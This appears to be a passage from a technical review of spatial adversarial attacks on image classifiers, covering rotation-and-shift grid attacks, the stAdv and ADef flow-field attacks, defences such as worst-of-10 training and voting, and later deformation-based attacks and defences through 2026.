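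Engstrom and colleagues argued that errors this easy to find should worry people outside security too, since objects in real images are often off-centre or tilted. The most relevant evidence for that argument is the effect of a single random rotation and shift, which no attacker chooses. It lowered accuracy by 32 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet. However, a 30-degree tilt was as likely as a 3-degree one in these tests, which is hardly true of most photographs. A random shift alone lowered accuracy by about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet.

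### Why following the gradient fails

The first-order attack has full access to the network and takes 200 steps, but on CIFAR-10 it only reduces accuracy to 62.7%, while one random rotation and shift reduces it to 60.9%. On ImageNet the two attacks are about equally effective. Engstrom and colleagues describe the first-order attack as better than random choice, but for ordinary networks this is true only on MNIST.

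The bilinear sampler of Jaderberg and colleagues supplies usable gradients almost everywhere, but the shape of the loss still makes gradient-based attacks difficult. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few random images, with rotation on one axis and left-right shift on the other. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the surface is jagged, with many small peaks. For MNIST, it has fewer peaks, but large areas are flat and give the attack no direction to follow.

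Suppose the loss for a photograph has a peak of 0.5 at 6 degrees and another of 3 at 22 degrees, with a dip between them at 12 degrees. A search that climbs the loss from 8 degrees stops at 6. It finds the higher peak only if it starts on the far side of the dip, so the outcome depends mostly on the random start. A step of fixed size can also jump over a narrow peak, which may be why the attack did slightly worse than a random draw on CIFAR-10. Ten random tries sample ten different parts of the loss surface.

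Engstrom and colleagues marked the angles at which networks misclassified 50 random images from each dataset, and found that the failures did not form one continuous range. A network could misclassify an image at one angle, classify it correctly a few degrees further on, and then misclassify it again. Testing only the largest rotation would miss many of these errors.

In pixel attacks, by contrast, the PGD runs that Mądry and colleagues started from 100,000 points around an image had all ended with similar losses. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that spatial attacks are harder for PGD because they have so few parameters. A search gets stuck only where no available direction increases the loss, and this probably happens more often with three parameters than with thousands of pixel values because there are fewer directions to try.

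Averaging over many images hides the jaggedness of the loss surface. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) shifted 1,000 ImageNet photographs by up to 10 pixels in each dimension and averaged the loss across the photographs at each position. The averaged surfaces for four networks were generally smooth, so the paper assumed that the networks were almost invariant to small shifts. But if each photograph has its peaks in different places, they even out in the average, and an attacker working on one photograph at a time can still use them.

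Engstrom and colleagues also cited the jagged loss surface to question ManiFool's gradient search, saying it was unclear how close ManiFool came to the result of an exhaustive search. On MNIST, ManiFool's transformations were at most 9% longer than those from Manitest's grid, which weakens the objection, at least for that dataset. ManiFool also has an easier task, because it needs to find only a nearby change of label, not the highest loss over a wide range.

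### Whether 30 degrees is a small change

A 30-degree tilt is easy to see, and it moves most of an image much further than the largest allowed shift. A corner pixel of a CIFAR-10 image lies 15.5 pixels from the centre along each axis, or about 21.9 pixels in a straight line. A rotation by 30 degrees moves it by

$$2 \times 21.9 \times \sin 15^\circ \approx 11.3 \text{ pixels},$$

compared with 3 pixels for the largest shift along one axis. The average over all pixels is about 6, and 8 degrees of rotation are enough to move the corners by 3 pixels. If rotations caused all the damage, one could fairly say that the attack succeeds only because its budget is generous.

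The separate searches show how much each kind of movement contributes. Accuracy under grid search was:

| Dataset | Unaltered | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 60.4% | 45.0% | 31.4% |

Rotations cause most of the drop in accuracy on all three datasets, so the objection has some merit. The networks would be more accurate under a tighter limit. In one of the workshop experiments, which combined movement with a pixel attack, the movements found by grid search were mostly at the edge of the allowed range, though not for every digit.

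Shifts of at most 3 pixels, small for an image 32 pixels wide, were enough to lower the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 26 points. The network had even trained on random shifts of up to 4 pixels. However, the attack's grid includes shifts of 1.5 pixels, which blur the image slightly, and the network may not have seen that blur in training. Training on random shifts still clearly helped, since shifts alone brought the accuracy of a network trained without them down to 46.1%.

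On MNIST, the combination of rotations and shifts matters most. Rotations alone fool the network on 28% of the digits and shifts alone on 10%, while both together fool it on 73%. Even if the first two groups had no digits in common, they would cover only 38%, so for at least 35% of the digits the attacker has to rotate and shift at once.

Later work also suggests that small movements can cause failures. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, the accuracy of every tested network falls steadily as the rotation grows from 0 to 20 degrees. Shifman and Weiss (2024) report in *Lost in Translation* that a one-pixel shift significantly changes how state-of-the-art networks represent about 40% of test images.

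A car tilted by 30 degrees is still a car, so a visibly tilted image can still be an adversarial example. Judging by the separate searches, the 2.8% on CIFAR-10 measures robustness to quite strong tilts, while the 66.2% is the fairer figure for changes that people would barely notice.

### Lost corners and black borders

Rotating or shifting an image pushes some of its content out of the frame. If the lost part contained something important, the network's error would be excusable. Engstrom and colleagues therefore put each CIFAR-10 and ImageNet picture on a larger black canvas, so that no allowed movement could cut anything off. They trained new networks on these padded pictures and repeated the attacks:

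| Grid search | CIFAR-10, original frame | CIFAR-10, black canvas | ImageNet, original frame | ImageNet, black canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts only | 66.2% | 83.4% | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| Rotations only | 24.7% | 12.4% | 45.0% | 23.8% |
| Both | 2.8% | 6.6% | 31.4% | 15.4% |

Losing part of the picture may explain some of the damage from shifts on CIFAR-10, since accuracy there is 17 points higher on the canvas. It cannot explain the rest, because even with the whole picture in view, the combined attack still succeeds on almost all CIFAR-10 images and the ImageNet network does much worse than before. One possible reason is that the network learned to rely on the photographs' position, since they were always in the middle of the canvas during training.

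The black wedges beside a rotated photograph could also confuse a network that has never seen them. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues filled the gaps on CIFAR-10 with a mirror image of the adjoining content. In what appears to be an earlier round of experiments, grid search left the ordinary network with 8.1% accuracy with black filling, instead of 2.8%, and 5.4% with mirrored filling. The attack therefore does not depend on the black wedges.

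The filling matters more for networks trained on rotated and shifted images. A network trained with black filling kept 59.9% accuracy against black-filled attacks but only 40.6% against mirrored ones. One trained with mirrored filling kept 54.0% against mirrored attacks but only 41.5% against black-filled ones. These networks had partly learned to handle one kind of border. Training with both fillings removed most of the gap, giving 57.0% against black-filled attacks and 52.6% against mirrored ones.

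### Networks that resist pixel attacks

By late 2017, PGD training had produced the first networks with solid resistance to l-infinity attacks. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether it also helped against rotations and translations. Under grid search, l-infinity-trained networks had 1.2% accuracy on MNIST and 6.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 26.0% and 2.8% for ordinary networks. They had no ImageNet network to test because nobody could yet train one efficiently and reliably against PGD.

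Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are "orthogonal", meaning that one has no effect on the other. The CIFAR-10 result roughly fits that description, but on MNIST, l-infinity training seems to have reduced spatial robustness. The l-infinity-trained MNIST network scored about the same as the ordinary one against rotations alone (72.0% versus 71.0%), but far lower against shifts alone (34.1% versus 89.8%). The workshop paper had already reported that grid search reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network to 0.00%.

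An attacker can also combine the two methods by moving the image first and then running PGD on its pixel values. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh had independently told Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues about a related attack, which adds a limited pixel change to a slightly rotated image with a few randomly flipped pixels. In the workshop experiments, a pixel attack lowered the l-infinity-trained network's accuracy by 2.1 points, random movement by about 20, and the combination by 40. Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues called the combined drop disproportionately high. After fuller experiments, they wrote in later versions only that the two effects roughly add up.

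Even if the effects of two kinds of attack only add up, combining them harms a defender who has prepared for just one. Two MNIST networks trained on rotated and shifted digits lost almost no accuracy when the test digits were only rotated and shifted at random. Also changing each pixel by at most 0.05 made them misclassify a further 20% of the test set.

The group also tried to train against both kinds of attack at once by adding l-infinity adversarial training to random rotations and shifts. Even at a budget of 0.1, the network learned nothing useful, which they took as evidence that the combined attack is strong. The network may also have been too small, since very small MNIST networks had already failed similarly under PGD training alone. Researchers later returned to joint defences.

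### Training on the worst of ten

The most obvious defence is data augmentation. Engstrom and colleagues rotated and shifted each training image at random within the range allowed to the attacker. They also tried a wider range, with rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to 4 pixels (32 on ImageNet).

A random movement is usually harmless, so the network spends much of its training on easy cases. PGD training solves this for pixel attacks by using gradients to search for the worst change to each image, but gradients are a poor guide to the worst rotation and shift. Trying every position in the grid for every training image would be far too slow. If classifying an image takes about as long as computing the gradient that updates the weights, grid search would take 388 times as much work as ordinary training (776 units per image instead of two).

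Worst-of-10 training is a cheap approximation. Each time an image comes up, the procedure draws ten random movements, measures the loss on each and trains only on the one with the highest loss. This takes ten classifications and one weight update, or 11 units of work instead of two, and so makes training roughly six times slower. The table gives accuracy under grid search:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
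|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Random movements, attack range | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Random movements, wider range | 97.0% | 61.7% | 33.9% |
| Worst-of-10, attack range | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| Worst-of-10, wider range | 97.9% | 71.2% | 50.2% |

The earlier version of the paper says that augmentation greatly improves robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but less so on ImageNet. This is more accurate than the 2019 version, which describes the gain as relatively small. That description fits only ImageNet, where random movements improved robustness by less than two points and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.0% to 66.0%. On the other two datasets, augmentation accounted for most of the gain in robustness.

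Worst-of-10 training made the largest difference on ImageNet, where it raised robust accuracy by 21 points and left accuracy on unaltered photographs practically unchanged at 76.1%. Ordinary augmentation lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten points. The reason for this difference is not obvious, since both methods train almost entirely on moved images.

Engstrom and colleagues believed that a better search for the worst movement would help further. They also said their method appeared more effective than training on ManiFool's transformations, and attributed the difference to the limits of gradient search. But the comparison is loose, because the two groups used different movements, amounts of training and measures of robustness.

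### Taking a vote

The second defence changes how the network classifies an image, without changing its training. It makes ten copies of the image, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the image size, then classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The idea is that relatively few rotations and shifts fool the network, so another small one is likely to undo the attacker's. But if the attacker has already rotated the image by 30 degrees, the network may have to classify it at 45 degrees.

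Voting strengthens whichever answer the network tends to give. Suppose there are only two labels, the ten answers are independent, and the correct label needs at least six votes. The vote is then correct with probability 0.85 if each answer is correct with probability 0.7, but only 0.17 if each is correct with probability 0.4.

This helps explain why voting did little for some ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 2.8% to 7.9% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92.6% to 80.4%. On MNIST, it reduced robust accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%. Voting helped the ordinary ImageNet network more, raising robust accuracy from 31.4% to 40.2% while lowering accuracy on unaltered photographs by about three points.

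Voting worked better for networks trained on moved images. With worst-of-10 training on the wider range, voting raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 81.5%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 91.0% to 93.4%. The second gain makes sense because these networks had rarely seen an image in its original position, and they classified randomly moved images slightly better than unaltered ones.

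Every classification now takes ten times as much computation, on top of the slower training. Because the votes are random, an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly also gets a new chance each time. RobustBench's objection to randomised defences is that they obstruct gradient-based attacks, which matters less here because grid search uses no gradients.

The best combinations of the two defences reached a robust accuracy of 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. The ImageNet network misclassified 25% of the photographs without an attack and about 44% under attack, so rotations and shifts added about 19 percentage points of error.

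## 2018: attacks that bend the image smoothly

A rotation and a shift take three numbers to describe, and an attacker can cover most of the possible combinations in a few hundred tries. Bending an image can move every pixel by a different amount. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, each with a horizontal and a vertical displacement, so the attacker has to choose 1,568 numbers. That is too many for a grid search, so the attacker has to use gradients again.

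Two groups worked out how to do this at about the same time. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues presented their attack, stAdv, in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* in January 2018. Alaifari and colleagues followed with ADef in April. Their method had first appeared in Gauksson's 2017 master's thesis, and they came across stAdv only while writing their paper.

### The flow field in stAdv

The flow field φ gives each pixel p of the altered image a displacement φ(p) to the place in the original where the attack reads its value. With bilinear interpolation, the loss has a slope with respect to every displacement. The attack looks for the flow field that solves

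$$\min_{\varphi}\; M(x_\varphi) + \lambda \sum_{p}\sum_{q \in N(p)} \|\varphi(p)-\varphi(q)\|_2,$$

where x_φ is the altered image and N(p) is the set of pixels next to p. The first term, M, is the logit margin from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which stays at zero once the target label has caught up with its strongest rival. The second term is the smoothness penalty, which adds up how differently neighbouring pixels move. Xiao and colleagues set its weight λ to 0.05 in their main experiments and used L-BFGS to find the solution. The search needs no box constraint, because every new value is an average of existing ones and so stays between 0 and 1.

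Take a row of five pixels with an edge between the second and the third:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Displacement to the right | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| New value | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Pixel 2 now takes its value from a quarter of the way across the edge, so it rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Pixels 3 and 4 also move, but everything around them is equally bright, so their values stay the same. The displacements in each of the four neighbouring pairs differ by 0.25, for a total of 1. The formula counts each pair twice, once from each side, so the penalty is 2, or 0.1 after multiplying by λ. This bend lowers the total loss if it reduces the target's deficit by more than 0.1 logits.

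A uniform shift produces exactly the same row with no penalty. If all five pixels take their values from a quarter of a pixel to the right, pixel 2 again rises to 0.3 and the others stay as they were. All the displacements are now equal, so every difference between neighbours is zero, and so is the penalty. A uniform shift by ten pixels also has zero penalty, because the penalty measures how unevenly an image moves, not how far.

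A rotation, by comparison, incurs a large penalty. Turning an image by 10 degrees makes the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by 2 sin 5°, or about 0.17 pixels. An MNIST digit has 1,512 neighbouring pairs, so the weighted penalty comes to about 26, several times the 5-logit lead in the earlier example of an ordinary network.

Leaving shifts unpenalised suits the attack as long as the shifts are small, but in principle it lets the optimiser push an object halfway out of the frame. The margin term helps discourage this, because moving pixels further no longer lowers it once the target label's score matches the highest score among the other labels.

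The penalty also adds up plain differences instead of their squares. Along a row, a displacement that rises gradually from zero to one pixel therefore receives the same penalty as one that jumps by a full pixel. This discourages ragged flows but still allows a sharp tear.

### Where the bends fall

All the stAdv attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label. They succeeded on 99.95% to 100% of images against three MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10, they succeeded on 99.56% of images against a small ResNet with 0.47 million weights and on 98.84% against a wide ResNet with 46 million.

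The largest displacements lie along edges, because moving a reading point within an area of uniform color returns the same value and gains the attacker nothing. In an ImageNet photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the flow fell on the bike, although the picture also showed other objects. Different flows in roughly the same area made the network label the bike a goldfish, a Maltese dog or a tabby cat.

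Xiao and colleagues also varied λ to find the smallest deformation that still worked. They report a root mean square displacement of about 0.052 on MNIST, 0.0028 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0002 on ImageNet-style photographs, but give no unit. If the unit were pixels, rounding the photographs to 8 bits would erase most of the changes. The numbers make more sense as fractions of the image width, which would make them about 1.5, 0.09 and 0.06 pixels.

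### Whether people notice

Xiao and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to test how realistic the bent images look. They altered 600 photographs, showed each one next to its original for two seconds, and asked participants to choose the more realistic of the two. In 2,740 judgements, 93 people picked the altered image 47.0% of the time, with a margin of about two percentage points. Random guessing would give 50%, so people did slightly better than guessing at identifying the original.

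Viewers may miss a distortion in two seconds, and an image can look realistic while visibly differing from the original. Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, removed the time limit and asked 77 people whether the second image was the same as the first or slightly distorted. For stAdv images, 50.5% of the answers were "the same", compared with 87.0% when the two images were identical. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *SSTA*, gave a little over 20 participants 100 seconds per image and let them zoom in. The participants spotted more than 90% of the stAdv images.

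The conditions explain some of this, but the later groups probably also studied images that were bent more. Both measured their images with LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's internal features and calibrated against human judgements. The average stAdv image had an LPIPS distance of 0.021 in the study by Aydin and colleagues and 0.160 in *SSTA*, although both used the same set of competition photographs. The attack has no fixed limit on how far it can bend an image, so how visible the bending is depends on the settings and on when the search stops.

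*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gave stAdv three fixed budgets and compared it with pixel attacks on a 100-category version of ImageNet. The table shows how often people judged the altered image to be different from the original, and how often each attack succeeded against a network trained to resist that same attack:

| Attack and budget | Judged different | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
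| stAdv, small | 8% | 28.1% |
| l-infinity, 2/255 | 7% | 30.4% |
| stAdv, medium | 17% | 34.7% |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| stAdv, large | 37% | 55.4% |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 39% | 55.7% |

At comparable strength, the deformations were about as visible as pixel noise, and at the medium budget they were somewhat easier to see. Xiao and colleagues had expected moving pixels to look more natural than changing their values. That may be true in their MNIST comparison, where the pixel noise had an l-infinity budget of 0.3 and was plainly visible, but the advantage disappears when both attacks have modest budgets.

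### Networks trained to resist pixel attacks

Xiao and colleagues tested their images on networks with three kinds of adversarial training: on fast gradient sign images, on PGD images, and on pixel-attacked images made with several other networks (ensemble adversarial training). The attack success rates were:

| Networks | Fast gradient sign | Carlini-Wagner | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nine defended networks | 1.5% to 9.0% | 0.9% to 4.6% | 28.1% to 50.2% |
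| CIFAR-10, six defended networks | 4.7% to 22.8% | 7.6% to 21.4% | 29.6% to 49.2% |

The bent images clearly get past these defences far more often, but bending may not be the stronger attack. The pixel attacks had to stay within l-infinity limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the same limits the defenders had prepared for. The flow attack had only a smoothness penalty, which allows any movement that helps the attack enough to outweigh it. Xiao and colleagues could not have used a limit on changes in pixel values, but they could have limited how far pixels moved, as Alaifari and colleagues did three months later.

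It is also unclear which networks the images were made for. The paper describes an attacker with full access to the model, but says it tests the defences on images generated against the listed MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. This suggests that the images were made to fool undefended versions and then reused on the defended ones. The low scores of the pixel attacks fit this reading. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 44% of images under a direct fast gradient sign attack, twice the highest figure here. The gap could also come from counting only images that received the chosen wrong label, which is a stricter test.

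The order reversed when Aydin and colleagues reran the comparison with their own version of stAdv. Against a PGD-trained ResNet-50, stAdv succeeded on 27% of images, the fast gradient sign method on 32% and Carlini-Wagner on 68%. stAdv also had the lowest success rate of the three against the other two kinds of adversarial training. Aydin and colleagues give an l-infinity budget of 8/255 for these tests but don't say whether it applied to the flow attacks. If it did, it severely limited stAdv, since moving a sharp black-and-white edge by 0.03 pixels would use up the whole budget.

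### Blurring the image first

Another defence replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it before passing the image to the network. This restored the correct label for 59% to 80% of the bent MNIST digits and 45% to 50% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. Xiao and colleagues compare this with recovery rates of up to about 70% for fast gradient sign images and 80% for Carlini-Wagner images. They describe recovery from stAdv as "around 50%", which fits the CIFAR-10 results better than the MNIST ones.

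Blurring works less well against bends, probably because it softens an edge that has moved but leaves it in the wrong place. Pixel noise, by contrast, often alternates between lighter and darker, so averaging nine pixels cancels out much of it.

The defence fails when the attacker knows about it. Xiao and colleagues added the averaging step to the network as an extra layer and ran the attack on the combined network. Averaging has a simple gradient, so the search could account for the blur, and the attack succeeded almost every time. Carlini and Wagner had already defeated the same defence in this way with a pixel attack.

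### ADef: DeepFool with displacements

ADef asks how far each pixel would have to move for the network to change its answer, and applies the reasoning behind DeepFool to the flow field. Let f(x) be the original label's score minus a rival's, so that f is positive before the attack and zero at the boundary. DeepFool assumes that f is nearly linear in the pixel values. Alaifari and colleagues assume instead that it is nearly linear in the displacements:

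$$f(x_\varphi) \approx f(x) + \sum_p D(p)\cdot\varphi(p), \qquad D(p) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\,\nabla x(p).$$

Here ∇x(p) is the slope of the brightness at pixel p, in the horizontal and vertical directions. The chain rule gives D: moving the reading point changes the pixel's value at the rate ∇x(p), and changing the value alters the score at the rate ∂f/∂x_p. For a colour image, D adds up the products for the three channels. Setting the right-hand side to zero and choosing the solution with the smallest sum of squares gives

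$$\varphi = -\frac{f(x)}{\sum_p \|D(p)\|_2^2}\,D,$$

which is DeepFool's formula with D in place of the gradient.

Suppose three pixels have gradients of 3, 4 and 10, and the score is 1.3. The brightness changes by 1 per pixel of horizontal movement at the first pixel, by 0.5 at the second and not at all at the third. Multiplying each gradient by its brightness change gives D = (3, 2, 0), which has a squared length of 13. The step is −(1.3/13) × (3, 2, 0) = (−0.3, −0.2, 0). The first pixel now takes its value from 0.3 pixels further left and the second from 0.2 pixels further left, which lowers the score by 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, to zero. DeepFool would change the third pixel the most because it has the largest gradient, but ADef leaves it in place because moving it would not change its brightness.

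Like DeepFool, ADef repeats the step until the label changes. At each step, it can compare several rival labels and choose the one whose deformation has the smallest maximum displacement. If the search converges to the decision boundary, ADef enlarges the total displacement by 20% on MNIST or 10% on ImageNet.

### Smoothing and the 3-pixel limit

Left alone, this step moves edge pixels and leaves their neighbours behind, which can look ragged. ADef prevents this with a Gaussian filter S, which replaces each displacement with a weighted average of those around it, the nearest counting most. Simply smoothing the finished step would usually miss the boundary, because the averaged displacements no longer lower the score by the right amount. ADef therefore smooths D twice and adjusts the size of the step:

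$$\varphi = -\frac{f(x)}{\sum_p \|SD(p)\|_2^2}\,S(SD).$$

The filter gives two pixels the same weight in each other's averages, so the predicted change in the score is again exactly −f(x), and the smooth deformation is still aimed at the boundary. Smoothing is part of each step, whereas stAdv involves a tradeoff between smoothness and the attack's success.

Alaifari and colleagues measured a deformation by its largest displacement and counted an attack as successful only if no pixel moved by more than 3 pixels in total. The search itself does not enforce the limit. ADef keeps going until the label changes, and the researchers then discard any result that exceeds 3 pixels. The table gives success as a share of the images that each network had classified correctly, with averages over the successful attacks:

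| Network | Natural accuracy | Success | Largest displacement (pixels) | l-infinity change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 99.0% | 99.9% | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| MNIST-B | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 77.6% | 98.9% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 77.0% | 99.8% | 0.56 | 0.19 |

On photographs between 224 and 299 pixels wide, the attack usually succeeded while moving every pixel by less than 0.6 pixels. The deformed photographs look the same as the originals, although the l-infinity changes are about 25 times the common ImageNet budget of 2/255. It needed about four steps per photograph and considered only the label with the second-highest probability.

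The results on MNIST digits are less clear-cut, because the images are only 28 pixels wide and a displacement of 1.2 pixels can alter the shape of a stroke. Alaifari and colleagues noticed that some deformed digits had begun to resemble the target, such as a 4 whose top had curved slightly towards a 9. The displacement needed also depended on the target. Making the network classify one 9 as a 4 took a maximum displacement of 0.57 pixels, while making it classify the same 9 as a 1 took 2.53 pixels.

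Wider smoothing makes the attack harder, as repeated tests on Inception-v3 showed:

| Width of the filter (pixels) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 99.1% | 98.9% | 95.9% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Largest displacement (pixels) | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.17 |

Wide filters force large areas to move together, so the attack can no longer adjust each edge separately. The drop to 67.5% is partly due to the 3-pixel limit, which Alaifari and colleagues consider rather strict for very smooth deformations. Moving a whole region of a photograph by 4 pixels may be less noticeable than moving a single edge by 1 pixel.

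### Why the two attacks disagree on robust digits

ADef fooled PGD-trained MNIST networks on only 6.7% of images for MNIST-A and 20.4% for MNIST-B. Xiao and colleagues reported success rates of 28.1% to 49.8% for stAdv against networks with the same kind of training, so PGD training looks much less protective against bending in their results than in the ADef results.

Part of the gap comes from comparing different networks. MNIST-B has the same layers as Xiao and colleagues' model C, and with this design the figures are 20.4% and 28.1%. Their other two networks, with success rates close to 50%, have no counterpart in the ADef experiments.

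The remaining differences don't all favour the same attack. ADef should have had an advantage because it could aim for any wrong label, while stAdv had to reach a particular one. But ADef had to stay within 3 pixels, and stAdv had no such limit. If the stAdv images were made for undefended networks, a direct attack would probably have done even better. Xiao and colleagues do not give success rates for a fixed limit, so we can't tell which attack is stronger at a given amount of bending.

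ADef's low success rates probably also overstate how robust the networks are. A uniform shift of 3 pixels is a deformation within ADef's limit, and Engstrom and colleagues had found that shifts of up to 3 pixels along each axis reduced an l-infinity-trained MNIST network to 34.1% accuracy. They used a different network, and a diagonal shift can exceed 3 pixels in total, but the gap between their result and ADef's 6.7% is still large. ADef is unlikely to find such shifts because its filter on MNIST was only half a pixel wide. Each step therefore moves every edge in whichever direction helps locally, whereas shifting a digit requires all its edges to move the same way.

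PGD training may still protect against very small bends. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge by 0.3 pixels changes the pixel values beside it by 0.3, which is the l-infinity budget used in training. This could explain why ADef did so poorly, since it searches for many small local movements instead of one large shared movement.

### Training on deformed digits

Alaifari and colleagues also used ADef in place of PGD during training:

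| Network | Training attack | PGD success | ADef success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | PGD | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| MNIST-A | ADef | 100.0% | 54.2% |
| MNIST-B | PGD | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| MNIST-B | ADef | 100.0% | 45.1% |

Training on deformed digits cut ADef's success rate roughly in half, from more than 99%, but did not help against PGD with a budget of 0.3. Networks trained on pixel attacks resisted ADef much better than those trained on ADef itself.

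A possible reason is that ADef stops as soon as the label changes, so its images lie just across the boundary, and training on them may move the boundary only slightly. PGD uses its full budget and produces harder examples. Alaifari and colleagues called the result remarkable but wanted similar tests on ImageNet before drawing conclusions.

### Combining flows with noise and colour

Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, limited flow attacks on CIFAR-10 to moving each pixel by at most 1.6 pixels. They then applied a flow and a pixel attack to the same image. The two attacks complement each other. A flow can greatly change a pixel near an edge but has no effect on a flat background, which pixel noise can change, but only by a small amount.

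The same idea underlies Jordan and colleagues' proof that combining the two attacks can produce images that neither can produce alone. Suppose an attacker takes an image with a flat grey area and a sharp edge, slightly lightens the grey, and moves the edge by a pixel. No flow can make the first change, and the second exceeds the noise budget. Jordan and colleagues found that combined attacks caused more errors than either kind alone at the same perceptual distance, and that networks trained against one kind remained vulnerable to the other.

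Attacks can also make large but orderly changes to colour. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, applied a single function to the colour of every pixel, so that all pixels of the same red, for instance, became the same slightly lighter red. They applied stAdv's smoothness penalty to neighbouring colours instead of neighbouring positions, so that similar shades changed in similar ways. The colour attack alone reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 3.0% accuracy. Combined with flows and pixel noise, it reduced even an adversarially trained network to 3.6%, with no increase in LPIPS distance. However, the combined attack could make three kinds of change, each with its own limit, while the network had been trained against fewer.

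Aydin and colleagues split each image into one brightness channel and two colour channels and applied flows only to the colour, because people notice changes in brightness more readily than changes in colour. Outlines stay in place and the colours bleed slightly across them. The attack needs no smoothness penalty. It fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 98.1% of images, compared with 97.3% for stAdv, and its LPIPS distance was less than half of stAdv's. People judged 77.5% of the results to be the same as the original.

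This approach needs colourful images, so Aydin and colleagues excluded 1,467 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for having too little colour. Converting images to greyscale before classification would stop the attack entirely, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 93.7% to 86.3%.

### Fewer pixels, or no gradients

SSTA, the attack by Liu and colleagues from the human study above, restricts the flow to the most prominent object in the photograph. A separate program outlines the object, and the attack starts by distorting a small part of it, enlarging the area only if that fails. It also limits each displacement directly instead of using a smoothness penalty. SSTA succeeded on at least 99.86% of images against each of five ImageNet networks. Two of these were vision transformers, a newer design that divides the image into patches. Participants judged 89% of SSTA's images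 to be unaltered. stAdv succeeded on every image in the same tests, so SSTA's only improvement is that its changes are harder to see.

These flow attacks all use the network's gradients, but *STBA* (Liu, Lam and colleagues, 2024) does not. It separates an image into a blurred version and the fine detail that the blur removes, and moves only the detail. To find the deformation, it draws a batch of random flow fields, queries the classifier with each one, and shifts the average flow towards those that brought the image closer to being misclassified. The limit on each displacement starts small and grows during the search.

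With at most 1,000 queries per image, STBA fooled ordinary networks on 95.9% to 100% of images. Against sixteen adversarially trained networks, its success rate ranged from 45.0% to 95.9%, and with 10,000 queries it rose to at least 93.3%. Most rival query attacks were much less successful against these networks, although some beat STBA on three of the sixteen at 1,000 queries. The comparison has the same weakness as the stAdv paper's, because four of the six rivals had to keep every pixel change within 0.05, while STBA had a limit on movement instead.

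### Flow attacks in 2025 and 2026

The original formulation is still in use. *ARMOR* (2026), which combines several attacks on a classifier that distinguishes real images from fake ones, includes a flow attack with a smoothness penalty. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), which targets object recognition in radar images, describes the deformation with fewer numbers. It moves only a set of control points, and a thin-plate spline, a formula modelled on the bending of a thin metal sheet, gives a smooth displacement for every pixel between them. This makes the search easier to keep stable but limits the possible deformations.

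*Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) applies the idea to three-dimensional objects, which scanners record as clouds of separate points. Moving each point independently tends to produce attacks that do not transfer well, so the method deforms the shape as a whole. Earlier deformation attacks used control points that did not account for the object's structure, and often distorted it unnaturally.

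Bending is less useful as an aid to pixel attacks. Attackers often transform an image at random while computing gradients, so that the result depends less on one network and transfers better to others. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026), elastic bending used this way succeeded less than 70% of the time, and thin-plate splines less than 75%. Elastic bending fell more than ten percentage points short of perspective changes, which keep straight lines straight. According to the paper, local warping damages the structure of objects and so makes the gradients unreliable.

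Defenders can also use learned deformations to train models. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) does this for models that outline objects in images instead of naming them. During training, a second network takes the image and the outlines as input and predicts a limited displacement for each pixel to make the task harder. The displacements start at zero so that the main model can learn the basic task first. The outlines have to move with the image, because otherwise they would no longer match the deformed objects and the model would learn the wrong answer.

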